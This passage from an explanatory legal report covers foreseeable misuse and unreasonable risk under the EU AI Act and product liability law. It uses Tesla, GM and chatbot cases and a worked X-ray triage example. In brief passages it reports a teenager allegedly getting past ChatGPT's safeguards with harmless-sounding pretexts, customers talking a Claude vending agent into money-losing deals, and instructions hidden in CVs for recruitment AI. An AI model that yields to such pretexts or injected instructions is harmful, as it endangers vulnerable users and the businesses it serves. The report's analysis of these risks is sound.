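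The bans apply to all AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk. A provider breaks them by releasing a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. It can also break them with a general image generator, if all of these conditions hold:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- A user can get that outcome without significant technical modification.
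- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the outcome reliably, taking account of foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Under Article 9, a foreseeable misuse goes into the provider's risk assessment, but under Article 5(1a) it can make the product illegal and expose the provider to the Act's highest fines. The provider's main defence is the quality of its safeguards, because without them almost any capable image generator could foreseeably produce such material.

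The word "reproducible" seems to exclude one-off accidents, but the Act does not define it. Image generators produce different results each time, so the number of attempts matters. If a method works in 1% of attempts, a user has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. It would make sense to count such a method as reproducible, since a determined user can expect it to work.

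Under Recital 12 of the amending law, "adequate" safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The recital's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Providers should also consider "reasonably foreseeable circumvention". They have to expect users to reword refused requests, so a filter that works only when users don't try to evade it is unlikely to be enough.

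The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, whereas the recital would require only a sufficient reduction in its likelihood. The article takes precedence if they conflict, but a court could use the recital to decide what "reliably" means. The article probably doesn't require perfect prevention, since it also requires providers to correct misuse after it happens.

The limit on technical modification is also uncertain, especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Rebuilding most of a model is clearly a significant technical modification and rewording a prompt is not, but briefly retraining a model on new images is harder to classify. If every such change counted as significant, the developer of an open-weight model could escape responsibility for an alteration that many users predictably make. If none did, the developer might be responsible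 for copies it can no longer control. The recital partly accounts for this by tying the duty to correct misuse to how the provider released the system.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, argued that the ban in Article 5 should cover the misuse of open-weight models, as well as "gateway" sites that link to the tools. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs and found 50, including 46 women, whom the sites depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. For 22 MEPs, gateway pages put a link to an image tool beside the politician's biography or portrait. After findings like these, a provider could hardly call such misuse unforeseeable. But a page that only links to a tool may not be an AI system, in which case Article 5 would not cover it.

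Unlike a provider, a deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so an accidental image does not count. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*, "use" in Article 5 includes misuse "whether reasonably foreseeable or not". Someone with that purpose who finds an ingenious way around good safeguards may therefore break the law even though the provider has not.

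The Commission's guidelines on interpreting the new bans are still in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. On the day the bans took effect, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading through their services. It asked under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which can apply to some intermediaries that the AI Act does not cover.

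### A distracted driver and Tesla's Autopilot

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an American jury had to decide how responsible a carmaker is when a driver misuses an automated system. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone, bent to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

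In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused Tesla's request to set the verdict aside, saying the evidence "more than supported" it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which opposes the verdict, describes three safeguards that the plaintiffs argued the car should have had. These were a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. All three assume that some drivers will use Autopilot in the wrong place or stop watching the road. The plaintiffs also argued that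 Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

Tesla maintained that McGee alone was at fault and that the car was not defective, CBT News reported. Carscoops quoted the company as saying that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode some of the car's safety features.

The Chamber, a business lobby, added that the plaintiffs had identified no car on sale in 2019 that would have prevented the crash. The year matters because Florida law judges a design by the technical knowledge that existed when the maker built the product. The Chamber also warned that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for imaginary hazards and cause other collisions.

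One of Florida's tests for a defect is whether a product was as safe as ordinary consumers would expect when used as intended or "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". It is hard to argue that a driver looking away from the road was unforeseeable. The Chamber itself argued that Tesla had no need to warn about distracted driving because the danger was obvious, and a danger obvious to every driver should also be obvious to a carmaker. The Chamber's better argument is that a maker does not have to add every feature that might prevent a foreseeable misuse. Florida's other test requires the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

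The jury did not specify in its verdict which safeguard or warning it thought decisive. Tesla's appeal is pending before the federal appeals court for Florida, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Even if the verdict is upheld, it will show only that one jury could reasonably blame Tesla on this evidence. It would not require every carmaker to install the three safeguards.

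### Lawsuits over chatbots

Much of the argument in lawsuits over chatbots is about vulnerable users, especially teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company designed the app in a way that made children emotionally dependent on it. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, and pointed to safety features it had added for young users.

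In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including those for negligence and defective design. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the judge did not decide whether the company had caused the death or should have foreseen it. The company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026.

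The dispute over foreseeability is more direct in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old filed in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts over several months and gave him harmful information. They also allege that he got past its safeguards by giving harmless-sounding reasons for his questions, and that OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged hundreds of his messages.

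In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed, among other things, his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. It noted that its terms barred people under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent, and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its protections. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

These are the two sides' claims, not findings. OpenAI's claim that the misuse was unforeseeable looks like the weakest part of its defence. A company that forbids a use in its terms has thought of that use, and a developer that makes its model urge people to seek help expects some users to be in danger. OpenAI has a better argument if it can show that its safeguards were reasonable for a misuse it foresaw. In August 2025 it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The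 parents would still have to show that OpenAI knew this, or should have known it, before their son died that April.

A company that promotes a chatbot as safe for children will find it harder to argue that a child's use is misuse. GM had a similar problem with its brochure.

### Systems with an open-ended purpose

A general-purpose chatbot has no single intended use, so misuse is harder to identify than when a hospital uses an X-ray tool for something other than X-rays. If the provider advertises the chatbot as an assistant for any question, answering a question about chest pain is arguably part of its intended purpose, and the provider cannot dismiss a dangerous answer as the result of misuse.

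A provider of such a system also cannot list every misuse in advance, but it can group misuses by the harm they lead to, such as fraud, self-harm or excessive trust in medical advice, and consider which users and features make each one more likely. For instance, a feature that remembers earlier conversations might deepen a lonely user's dependence on the chatbot.

AI agents create more opportunities for misuse because they act as well as answer. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Employees talked it into steep discounts, and it lost money. Months later, an improved version ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The losses were trivial, but after the first trial it was foreseeable that customers would try to talk the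 agent into bad deals. Gardhouse and colleagues add that malicious misuse of agents gets relatively little attention in the AI Act itself. The voluntary code for general-purpose models requires much more, although its safety measures are for providers of the most capable models.

Often one company makes the model and another builds it into a product. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied this arrangement with staff from a bank, using the example of a system that ranks job applicants. The company that builds the high-risk system is responsible for its final compliance, but it may lack the technical information about the model needed to prove that the system complies. For example, it can foresee that an applicant might hide instructions to the AI in a CV, but it may not know how the model will react to them.

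### Whether warnings and terms of use move the line

A provider can use its instructions to narrow the intended purpose, but a use it excludes may still be a foreseeable misuse. Otherwise any provider could avoid its safety duty by forbidding everything except perfect use. The AI Act ranks information for users below safer design and protective measures, so a warning is usually the last resort.

In the Wheels case, GM argued that it had warned owners by letter not to overload their trucks, so failures on overloaded trucks should no longer count against it. The D.C. Circuit disagreed. GM had not admitted any defect in the letters, and one implied that short periods of overloading were harmless. GM also offered new wheels only for trucks with campers, which may have led other owners to think theirs were safe.

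Terms of use change some duties, such as the original maker's duty to help a company that turns the maker's system into a high-risk one. A clear term can also be evidence that a user knew about a danger. A warning is most convincing when it reaches the person who needs it at the right moment and the product and its advertising do not contradict it. A sentence deep in a hospital's contract is unlikely to help a doctor who is treating a patient.

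### Listing the misuses of the X-ray tool

No law prescribes a method for finding foreseeable misuses. The following procedure would be a reasonable way to do it:

1. Write down the intended purpose in detail, using the sales material as well as the manual. Include the patients, the equipment, the users and what they should do with the output.
2. Change each detail in turn. Ask who else might use the tool, on whom, with what equipment, and what else they might take the output to mean.
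3. Look for evidence. Watch people work, including on night shifts, and read complaints and accident reports about similar products.
4. Decide whether each use is intended, a foreseeable misuse or unforeseeable abuse, and record the reasons.
5. Estimate the harm from each foreseeable misuse, choose a response, and check that the response does not make things worse.

Suppose the maker built the X-ray tool for adults, but the hospital uses the same scanners for all ages. The tool will probably receive images of children, perhaps because software forwards every chest X-ray to it automatically. Children's chests differ from adults' in size and proportions, so the tool may perform badly on them.

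Suppose it receives 2,000 children's X-rays a year on top of the usual 100,000, and misses 10 of the 20 that show a collapsed lung. If 1 missed case in 25 again ends in serious harm, that is 0.4 serious harms a year, or two every five years. This is well below the two a year among adults, but each child with a collapsed lung faces ten times the risk of an adult with the same condition.

The software could read the patient's age and send children's images to a separate queue with a short deadline, since there are only five or six a day. This would be better than leaving them in the ordinary queue, where all 20 children with a collapsed lung would wait and, at the same rate, there would be 0.8 serious harms a year, twice as many as before. The software also needs a rule for patients whose age is missing or wrong, such as an unconscious teenager registered with a made-up date of birth. Neither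 the separate queue nor this rule requires retraining the model.

The other misuse is treating an unflagged image as normal. Suppose the tool flags 5,000 of the 100,000 images, including 950 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs. Of the 95,000 it does not flag, 50, or 1 in 1,900, show a collapsed lung. A doctor who reads 100 unflagged images a day would see a missed case about once every 19 working days. Because missed cases are so rare, a tired doctor could easily start to skim the unflagged images.

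The estimate of two serious harms a year assumes that a doctor eventually reads every image properly. If doctors give 10 of the 50 missed cases only a glance and send those patients home, and 1 in 5 of them comes to serious harm, that is 2 harms. The other 40 cases add 1.6 at the original rate, for a total of 3.6 a year. Patients with other diseases are also at risk, because the tool looks only for collapsed lungs and an unflagged image may still show a tumour.

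The manual should warn doctors about this, but the maker can do more through design. The software could label unflagged scans "not prioritised" instead of showing a green tick, and refuse to close a case until a doctor has opened the scan. The hospital could have a second doctor check a random sample of unflagged scans.

| Use of the tool | Category | Main reason | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
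| Adult's X-ray, which a doctor later reads | Intended purpose | Matches the instructions | Test performance before release |
| Child's X-ray | Foreseeable misuse | The same scanners serve all ages | Age check and a separate, faster queue |
| Doctor treats an unflagged scan as normal | Foreseeable misuse | Nearly all unflagged scans show no collapsed lung, and doctors are busy | Neutral label, required reading, random checks |
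| Hospital rewrites the software to send unflagged patients home without a doctor | Probably unforeseeable abuse | Requires deliberate alteration of the product | Forbid it in the contract and investigate any reports |

The last entry could become foreseeable. If the maker learned that two hospitals had rewritten the software in this way, it could reasonably expect a third to try.

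## What the law counts as an unreasonable risk

Once a maker has listed the foreseeable uses of its system and estimated the harm from each, it has to decide whether the remaining risk is too great. Legislators and courts have several tests for this, which can give different answers for the same product. The tests differ mainly in whether a maker may omit a precaution that costs too much relative to the harm it would prevent.

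Suppose the hospital with the X-ray tool could pay doctors to check every image for a collapsed lung soon after the tool has read it. This second reading would cost €1.5 million a year and prevent one of the two serious harms that the tool's misses cause each year. Suppose also that a court would value one serious harm at €1 million.

### The negligence formula

Anyone who injures another person through carelessness usually has to pay compensation. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for carelessness as a formula. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the employee in charge of it was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B), here the cost of keeping someone on board, with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). An owner is negligent if it omits a precaution for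 which

B < P × L

The harbour was busy with wartime traffic, and tugs were constantly moving the barges. Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone on board during daylight working hours.

The second reader would cost €1.5 million and prevent one serious harm valued at €1 million, so the hospital is not negligent for not using one. The €2 million value of both harms is the wrong figure to use because the second reader would prevent only one of them.

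Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, list four factors that common-law courts consider: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, how much the precaution would cost, and how much less useful it would make the activity. Legal writers in France and Germany mention the same four. Judges seldom have precise figures for any of them, so they rarely calculate the balance and mostly try to avoid an obvious disproportion between the precaution and the risk.

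The result also depends on the value assigned to preventing a serious harm, and people can reasonably disagree about that value. At €1.6 million per harm, the formula would require the second reader. In 2024 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at more than $13 million. The formula also leaves out who pays and who suffers. The hospital saves €1.5 million, one more patient a year is seriously harmed, and that patient may receive no compensation because the hospital was not negligent.

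Juries may dislike the calculation. In 1973 Ford sent US regulators an estimate that safer fuel systems, which would prevent fires in rollover crashes, would cost $11 per vehicle for 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million. They would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles, which Ford valued at $49.5 million in total, so the change was not worth making under Hand's formula. The regulator had supplied the value of about $200,000 per life, but the document became notorious as proof that Ford had put a price on its customers' lives. A company that fears the same reaction has a reason not to write down its calculations.

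### Two tests for defective products

American courts also hold manufacturers liable for defective products. They use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Some states use one, and some, like Florida, use both.

Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The injured person does not have to propose a better design or calculate its cost. But a product with an obvious danger can pass the test even if the maker could easily have removed the danger. Consumers may also have no clear expectations about complicated technology, and California's Supreme Court restricted the test for that reason in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which a wheel came loose in a collision and injured the driver's ankles. The court held that jurors can use the test only when they know from everyday experience how safe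 the product should be, and that few people know how a wheel assembly should behave in a complicated crash.

Patients might expect an X-ray tool to flag a lung that has collapsed completely, but they can't judge from everyday experience whether missing 50 of every 1,000 collapsed lungs is too many.

Under the *risk-utility test*, the court compares the product's design with an alternative. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges whose summaries of the law many courts follow, adopted a version of this test in 1997. In that version, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

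Suppose an injured patient argues that the maker should have set the X-ray tool to flag 8,000 images a year instead of 5,000, so that it would miss 30 collapsed lungs instead of 50. If 1 in 25 misses causes serious harm, the change would reduce serious harms from misses from 2 a year to 1.2. But the longer priority queue would delay the patients whom the tool flags correctly. If those delays caused 0.3 serious harms a year, the change would prevent a net 0.5 serious harms a year. The court would weigh that benefit against any extra cost and inconvenience.

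The injured person usually has to prove that the alternative design was reasonable, which can require expensive experts. But in California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff has had to show only that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This difference matters for AI because the maker usually holds the training data and test results.

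AI also makes alternative designs harder to compare. A guard on a saw protects every user, but a retrained model may catch 20 collapsed lungs that the old one missed while missing a few that the old one caught. The alternative model might be safer overall and still have missed the collapsed lung of the patient who is suing.

### Loss of control and the later GM cases

In the Wheels case, the D.C. Circuit called for a commonsense reading of "unreasonable risk" in the Vehicle Safety Act, but the case was mainly about what counts as a defect. In two more cases against General Motors in 1977, the company conceded a defect but argued that the risk was too small to be unreasonable.

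The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as Pitman Arms, concerned a steering part in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs that left the driver unable to steer when it broke. GM argued that the part broke only under the high stress of parking and other slow manoeuvres, and that failures then were not dangerous. Its expert predicted that failures in the roughly 40,000 cars still on the road would cause one incapacitating injury and one lesser injury over the rest of the cars' lives, with less than a 1% chance of a death. A professional driver who tested the failure for the government found that a car turning at 5 miles per hour entered the oncoming lane in little more than a second. Another government expert estimated that a typical driver would take more than 1.6 seconds to start braking.

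The trial judge ruled for GM, but the appeals court reversed in a few paragraphs. It relied on three undisputed facts: GM had sold six times as many replacement parts for these models as for those of adjacent years, parts had broken while people were driving, and a driver whose part broke had lost control. The majority held that these facts were enough to prove an "unreasonable risk of accidents" and did not discuss the predicted number of injuries.

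Judge Harold Leventhal, who dissented in part, would have held a new trial. He thought a systematic defect in a vital part creates a strong presumption of unreasonable risk, but the manufacturer should have a chance to show that the failures happen only where they are harmless. He distinguished such a defect from the occasional faulty car, because a manufacturer that tried to eliminate every isolated fault would have to charge prohibitive prices. He also thought GM's prediction rested on too little data, because GM had relied on the small number of complaints when it could have asked its dealers and customers what happened when the part broke.

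Later in 1977 the D.C. Circuit decided the Carburetors case. A metal plug in the carburettors of some 1965 and 1966 Chevrolets and Buicks could come loose and let petrol spill into the engine compartment. Owners had reported at least 665 fires, with 1 to 15 injuries. GM predicted at most three more injuries because most of the faulty plugs had already failed and many of the cars were off the road.

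The court accepted GM's figures for the sake of argument and still ruled against it. The judges reasoned that a sudden engine fire is so dangerous that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries from an admitted defect was "unreasonably large". They also did not want to give other manufacturers a reason to stall by letting GM win because most of the fires had already happened. About seven years earlier, regulators had decided not to order a warning because GM predicted that failures would decline, and the prediction had proved wrong.

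Cost still mattered in principle, but the order required GM only to notify owners, which is cheap, and GM had failed to meet its own assembly standards. The case therefore only weakly supports requiring an expensive redesign to prevent one or two injuries.

The government lost the X-cars case, *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987). It had alleged that the rear wheels of GM's 1980 X-cars locked too early under braking, which could make the cars spin. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the US District Court for the District of Columbia summarised Pitman Arms as a rule that any defect involving a loss of control presumptively poses an unreasonable risk. But he found no defect. A wheel can lock even when the brakes work perfectly, if the driver presses too hard for the road conditions.

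Jackson also ruled that, even if there had been a defect, the risk was not unreasonable. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988) lists the three factors he considered:

- how severe the harm was
- how often it happened in these cars compared with others
- the economic, social and safety consequences of reducing the risk

GM and the government had tested 302 X-cars and 528 comparable cars, and the X-cars braked at least as well. Making the rear wheels lock later would have made the front wheels lock earlier, which lengthens stopping distances and prevents the driver from steering. The government had more than 4,000 complaints, but most drivers cannot tell whether a skid came from the car or the road. The complaints had also surged after the government released a film of an X-car spinning out of control, which an estimated 53 million people saw on television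 news.

The appeals court upheld the judgment because the government had not proved a defect across the whole class of cars. The three-factor test therefore has only a trial court's authority, though it is the most systematic version of the commonsense approach in these cases.

These decisions do not govern medical software, but their distinction is useful. A missed collapsed lung resembles a skid, because it can happen even with a well-made tool. Showing that the tool is defective would require comparing it with similar tools on the same images. If a programming error made the tool skip every patient whose name contains an accent mark, the case would look more like Carburetors. The tool would not meet its maker's own specification, more failures would be certain, and a warning would cost little. The maker could hardly defend failing to warn by predicting only one or two more injuries.

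The commonsense test works best for vivid failures such as fires and broken steering. It includes no method for deciding when a small increase in an ordinary danger becomes unreasonable, so judges must rely on their own sense of what is dangerous.

### One phrase in two American statutes

Congress has used the words "unreasonable risk" in laws on both consumer products and chemicals, but cost plays a different part in each.

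The Consumer Product Safety Commission can set safety standards for household products. Under the U.S. Code, each requirement in a standard must be "reasonably necessary to prevent or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury". To propose a mandatory rule, the Commission must publish an analysis of the rule's potential benefits and costs. Before issuing the rule, it must find that the expected benefits "bear a reasonable relationship" to the costs and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk. The Code of Federal Regulations contains these findings for a rule meant to prevent children from getting trapped in bunk beds.

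Courts have enforced this balancing. In *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1978), a federal appeals court struck down a requirement for warning signs on swimming pool slides, partly because the Commission had not shown that the signs would work well enough to justify their effect on sales.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) similarly used to have to weigh a chemical's danger against costs and other considerations before it could call the risk unreasonable, according to the environmental advocacy group EDF (2015). In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban, objecting among other things that part of it would cost $200–300 million and save about seven lives.

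Congress changed the test in 2016. Under the U.S. Code, the EPA must now decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". It must also consider groups who are more exposed or more susceptible than the general population. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must restrict the chemical enough to remove that risk.

The EPA considers cost at this later stage, when it chooses among restrictions. It must consider the effects on the economy, small businesses and innovation, and whether feasible substitutes will be available. If either a ban or better ventilation would remove the unreasonable risk, the EPA can choose the cheaper option. It generally cannot leave an unreasonable risk in place just because removing it would be expensive, but the law allows exemptions for some critical uses.

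Under the chemicals approach, a regulator would first decide whether the X-ray tool's two serious harms a year were unreasonable, without considering the cost of a second reader. If they were, the hospital would have to reduce them, but it could look for a cheaper way to do so. Under the consumer product approach, the regulator would compare costs and benefits before requiring a second reader. The weakness of the chemicals approach is that the statute gives no threshold, so the EPA needs some basis other than cost for deciding how much danger is unreasonable.

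A country that took the threshold for the OECD's Principle 1.4 from its consumer product law could therefore judge the same risk differently from one that took it from its chemicals law, even if both statutes used the principle's wording.

### Safe and defective products in the EU

Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied to consumer products since December 2024, a product is safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk or "only the minimum risks compatible with the product's use". Any remaining risks must also be acceptable and consistent with a high level of consumer protection. The definition does not mention cost. But under the regulation a product is not dangerous merely because a higher level of safety is feasible or a safer product is on sale, so "minimum" cannot mean the lowest achievable risk.

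The X-ray tool is outside this regulation because it is not a consumer product, but the EU's law on compensation covers it. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. The injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires.

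This resembles the American consumer-expectation test, but judges decide what the public at large is *entitled* to expect, which may be more or less than people actually expect. They must consider, among other things:

- the product's instructions and reasonably foreseeable use
- its ability to keep learning after release
- safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity
- the needs of the people it is for
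- any failure to prevent damage, if preventing damage is the product's purpose

Courts can hold medical products to a high safety standard. In a 2015 case about Boston Scientific pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a model has a potential defect, every device of that model can count as defective, even without proof that a particular device has the fault. The court relied on how vulnerable the patients were and how much they depended on the devices. A patient with a collapsed lung is also vulnerable, but depends less on the X-ray tool because a doctor will eventually read the image.

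The directive does not mention the cost of precautions. A court could still consider cost indirectly, by reasoning that nobody is entitled to expect a precaution that would make a product unaffordable. A maker has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can depart from this in some circumstances.

Under the directive, courts also presume that a product was defective if the injured person shows that it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. Once the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply, a patient who proves that the X-ray tool's maker breached Article 9 may not need to prove the defect separately. Compensation claims, as well as fines, could therefore depend on what "acceptable" risk means in that article.

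### The argument over "as far as possible"

Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to take measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not define "acceptable".

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission wanted providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that this was unworkable, because a provider can always add one more precaution and needs to know when to stop. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which added reasonableness and the weighing of costs and benefits.

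Their main evidence came from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider cost when reducing risk. A revised version stated that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce all risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices reported confusion about when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino reasoned that if companies are going to consider cost anyway, regulators and the public are better off seeing the calculation.

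In practice, certifiers came to accept "state of the art" measures as proof that a manufacturer had reduced risks as far as possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino objected that "state of the art" often means little more than current industry practice, which companies can change for commercial reasons. They cited Google, which had announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept, to keep up with OpenAI.

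They also pointed out that precautions can make a product less useful. A speed limit of five kilometres per hour would prevent many deaths, but cars would lose most of their usefulness. EU medical device law takes account of this by requiring manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible *without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio*. The Commission left that qualification out of its AI proposal.

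A reasonableness standard can also be stricter than a duty to reduce risk "as far as possible". A company might do everything technically possible to make a system safer and still leave a serious danger. If the system has little benefit, a reasonable person would keep it off the market.

One objection is that providers would be weighing other people's safety against their own profits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledged this, and accepted that the Commission's wording at least signalled that regulators would not tolerate recklessness. They proposed requiring companies to resolve doubts in favour of safety and to involve the people affected, and having regulators issue guidance. This would help, but providers would still produce most of the estimates. Their argument therefore supports making the calculations open more than it supports trusting providers to make them.

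The final Act contains some of the Parliament's proposals but not others:

| Parliament's proposal for Article 9 | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Identify "reasonably foreseeable" risks | Adopted |
| Take "appropriate and targeted" measures | Adopted |
| Reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" through design and development | Adopted |
| Residual risk must be "reasonably judged" acceptable | Adopted without "reasonably" |
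| Weigh measures against the system's benefits and goals | Not adopted |
| Involve experts and outside stakeholders when relevant | Not adopted |

Some legal scholars think the final wording allows an ordinary cost-benefit test, while others doubt that a provider can use a system's benefits to justify its risks. On a strict reading, "technically feasible" refers only to what engineers can do, whatever it costs. Legislators removed both the word "reasonably" and the weighing of benefits, which supports this reading.

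However, a duty to adopt every feasible measure would make the words "appropriate and targeted" almost meaningless. Article 9 also requires "an appropriate balance" in implementing the Act's requirements, and one of the Act's stated aims is to support innovation. No court has settled the question, because the requirements do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### ALARP and the second reader

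Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested a compromise that British safety engineers have used for decades, which is to reduce a risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). The idea goes back to *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a fall of rock. The English Court of Appeal held that an employer can omit a precaution only if the employer proves that its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

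In 2007 the European Commission failed to persuade the EU's Court of Justice that British law breached an EU directive by requiring employers to protect workers only "so far as is reasonably practicable". The case was not about AI, but it weakens the argument that EU safety law can never take cost into account.

Engineers sometimes express gross disproportion as a number, called the *disproportion factor*. With a factor of 3, a company must take a precaution unless it costs more than three times the value of the harm it would prevent. The second reader costs €1.5 million, which is less than 3 × €1 million, so ALARP requires it. The negligence formula, in effect, uses a factor of 1. A strict rule of technical feasibility sets no limit on cost and would require the second reader even at €50 million a year.

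Britain's Health and Safety Executive has no fixed factor, but its guidance mentions suggestions of up to 3 for risks to workers, and of 2 to 10 for risks to the public depending on how high the risk is. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this sliding scale suits AI, which can create small chances of very severe harm. But the choice of factor can decide the case, since the hospital could do without the second reader at any factor below 1.5.

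The answer can also change if the hospital splits the precaution into parts. Suppose the second reader could check only emergency patients, who are more likely to have a collapsed lung, for €400,000 a year. This would prevent 0.6 serious harms a year. Checking everyone else would cost another €1.1 million a year and prevent another 0.4 serious harms.

| Precaution | Cost per serious harm prevented | Negligence formula | ALARP, factor 3 | Strict technical feasibility |
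|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader for emergency patients | €0.67 million | Required | Required | Required |
| Extending it to all other patients | €2.75 million | Not required | Required | Required |
| Second reader for everyone, as one package | €1.5 million | Not required | Required | Required |

A hospital that assessed only the whole package would wrongly conclude that the negligence formula required nothing. With a factor of 2, ALARP would require the package at €1.5 million per harm, but not the extension by itself at €2.75 million. It makes more sense to assess each part separately. Otherwise, the hospital might accept an expensive measure of poor value because it is combined with a cheap and effective one, or reject both because of the expensive one.

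Under the AI Act, it also matters who would supply the second reader. The duty to reduce risks as far as technically feasible covers the system's design and development, which are the provider's responsibility. The provider could design the software to require a second reading before anyone closes a case, but the hospital would have to employ the doctors. If a court treated the second reader as a staffing measure, a different part of Article 9(5) would apply, which requires "adequate" control measures "where appropriate". The court might then not make the provider require a second reader, even if it read "technically feasible" strictly.

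### Choosing the figures

All of these calculations depend on estimates that the provider can influence. Gasiola and colleagues fear "risk hacking" when companies classify their systems, but it can also happen when providers of high-risk systems assess risks under Article 9.

A provider can make a risk look small by choosing which event's probability to report. The chance that a particular X-ray leads to serious harm through a miss is 1 in 50,000. If such harms occur independently at an average of two a year, the chance of at least one in the hospital during a year is about 86%. Both figures are correct, but a provider that reported only the smaller one could mislead a regulator.

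A provider can also avoid collecting data. If it follows only 10,000 X-rays, it has about an 82% chance of seeing no serious harm. If it sees none, an assessor who estimates probability only from observed frequency would put the risk at zero. Gasiola and colleagues point out that this rewards providers for collecting less data. A more cautious assessor would use the upper end of the range of risks consistent with the data, and that upper end rises as the data get scarcer.

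Multiplying probability by severity can also hide how many people a single fault could harm. The X-ray tool causes an average of two serious harms a year. A fault with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of seriously harming 2,000 patients across many hospitals would have the same average, but most people would consider it a different kind of risk. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which an assessor considers how bad a harm could be before asking how likely it is. They also recommend estimating risk in several ways, because no single interpretation of probability suits every system.

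Judge Leventhal's opinion in Pitman Arms suggests another remedy. He would have made GM bear the consequences of failing to gather data, instead of treating a lack of complaints as evidence of safety. Under a similar rule in the new Product Liability Directive, if a maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when a judge orders it to, the judge presumes the product was defective. But that rule applies only to evidence the maker has, so it would not help a patient if the company that made the X-ray tool never counted the tool's misses.

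## Setting a risk limit for a particular system

None of the legal tests for unreasonable risk gives the X-ray tool's maker a number to test against, so the maker has to turn the legal test into a *risk limit*, the level of residual risk above which it will not release the tool. It has to set this limit before it sees any results, because otherwise it could choose one that the tool already meets. Article 9(8) of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

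Companies that make self-driving cars have worked on this problem for years, because their industry defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk".

### How car engineers define unreasonable risk

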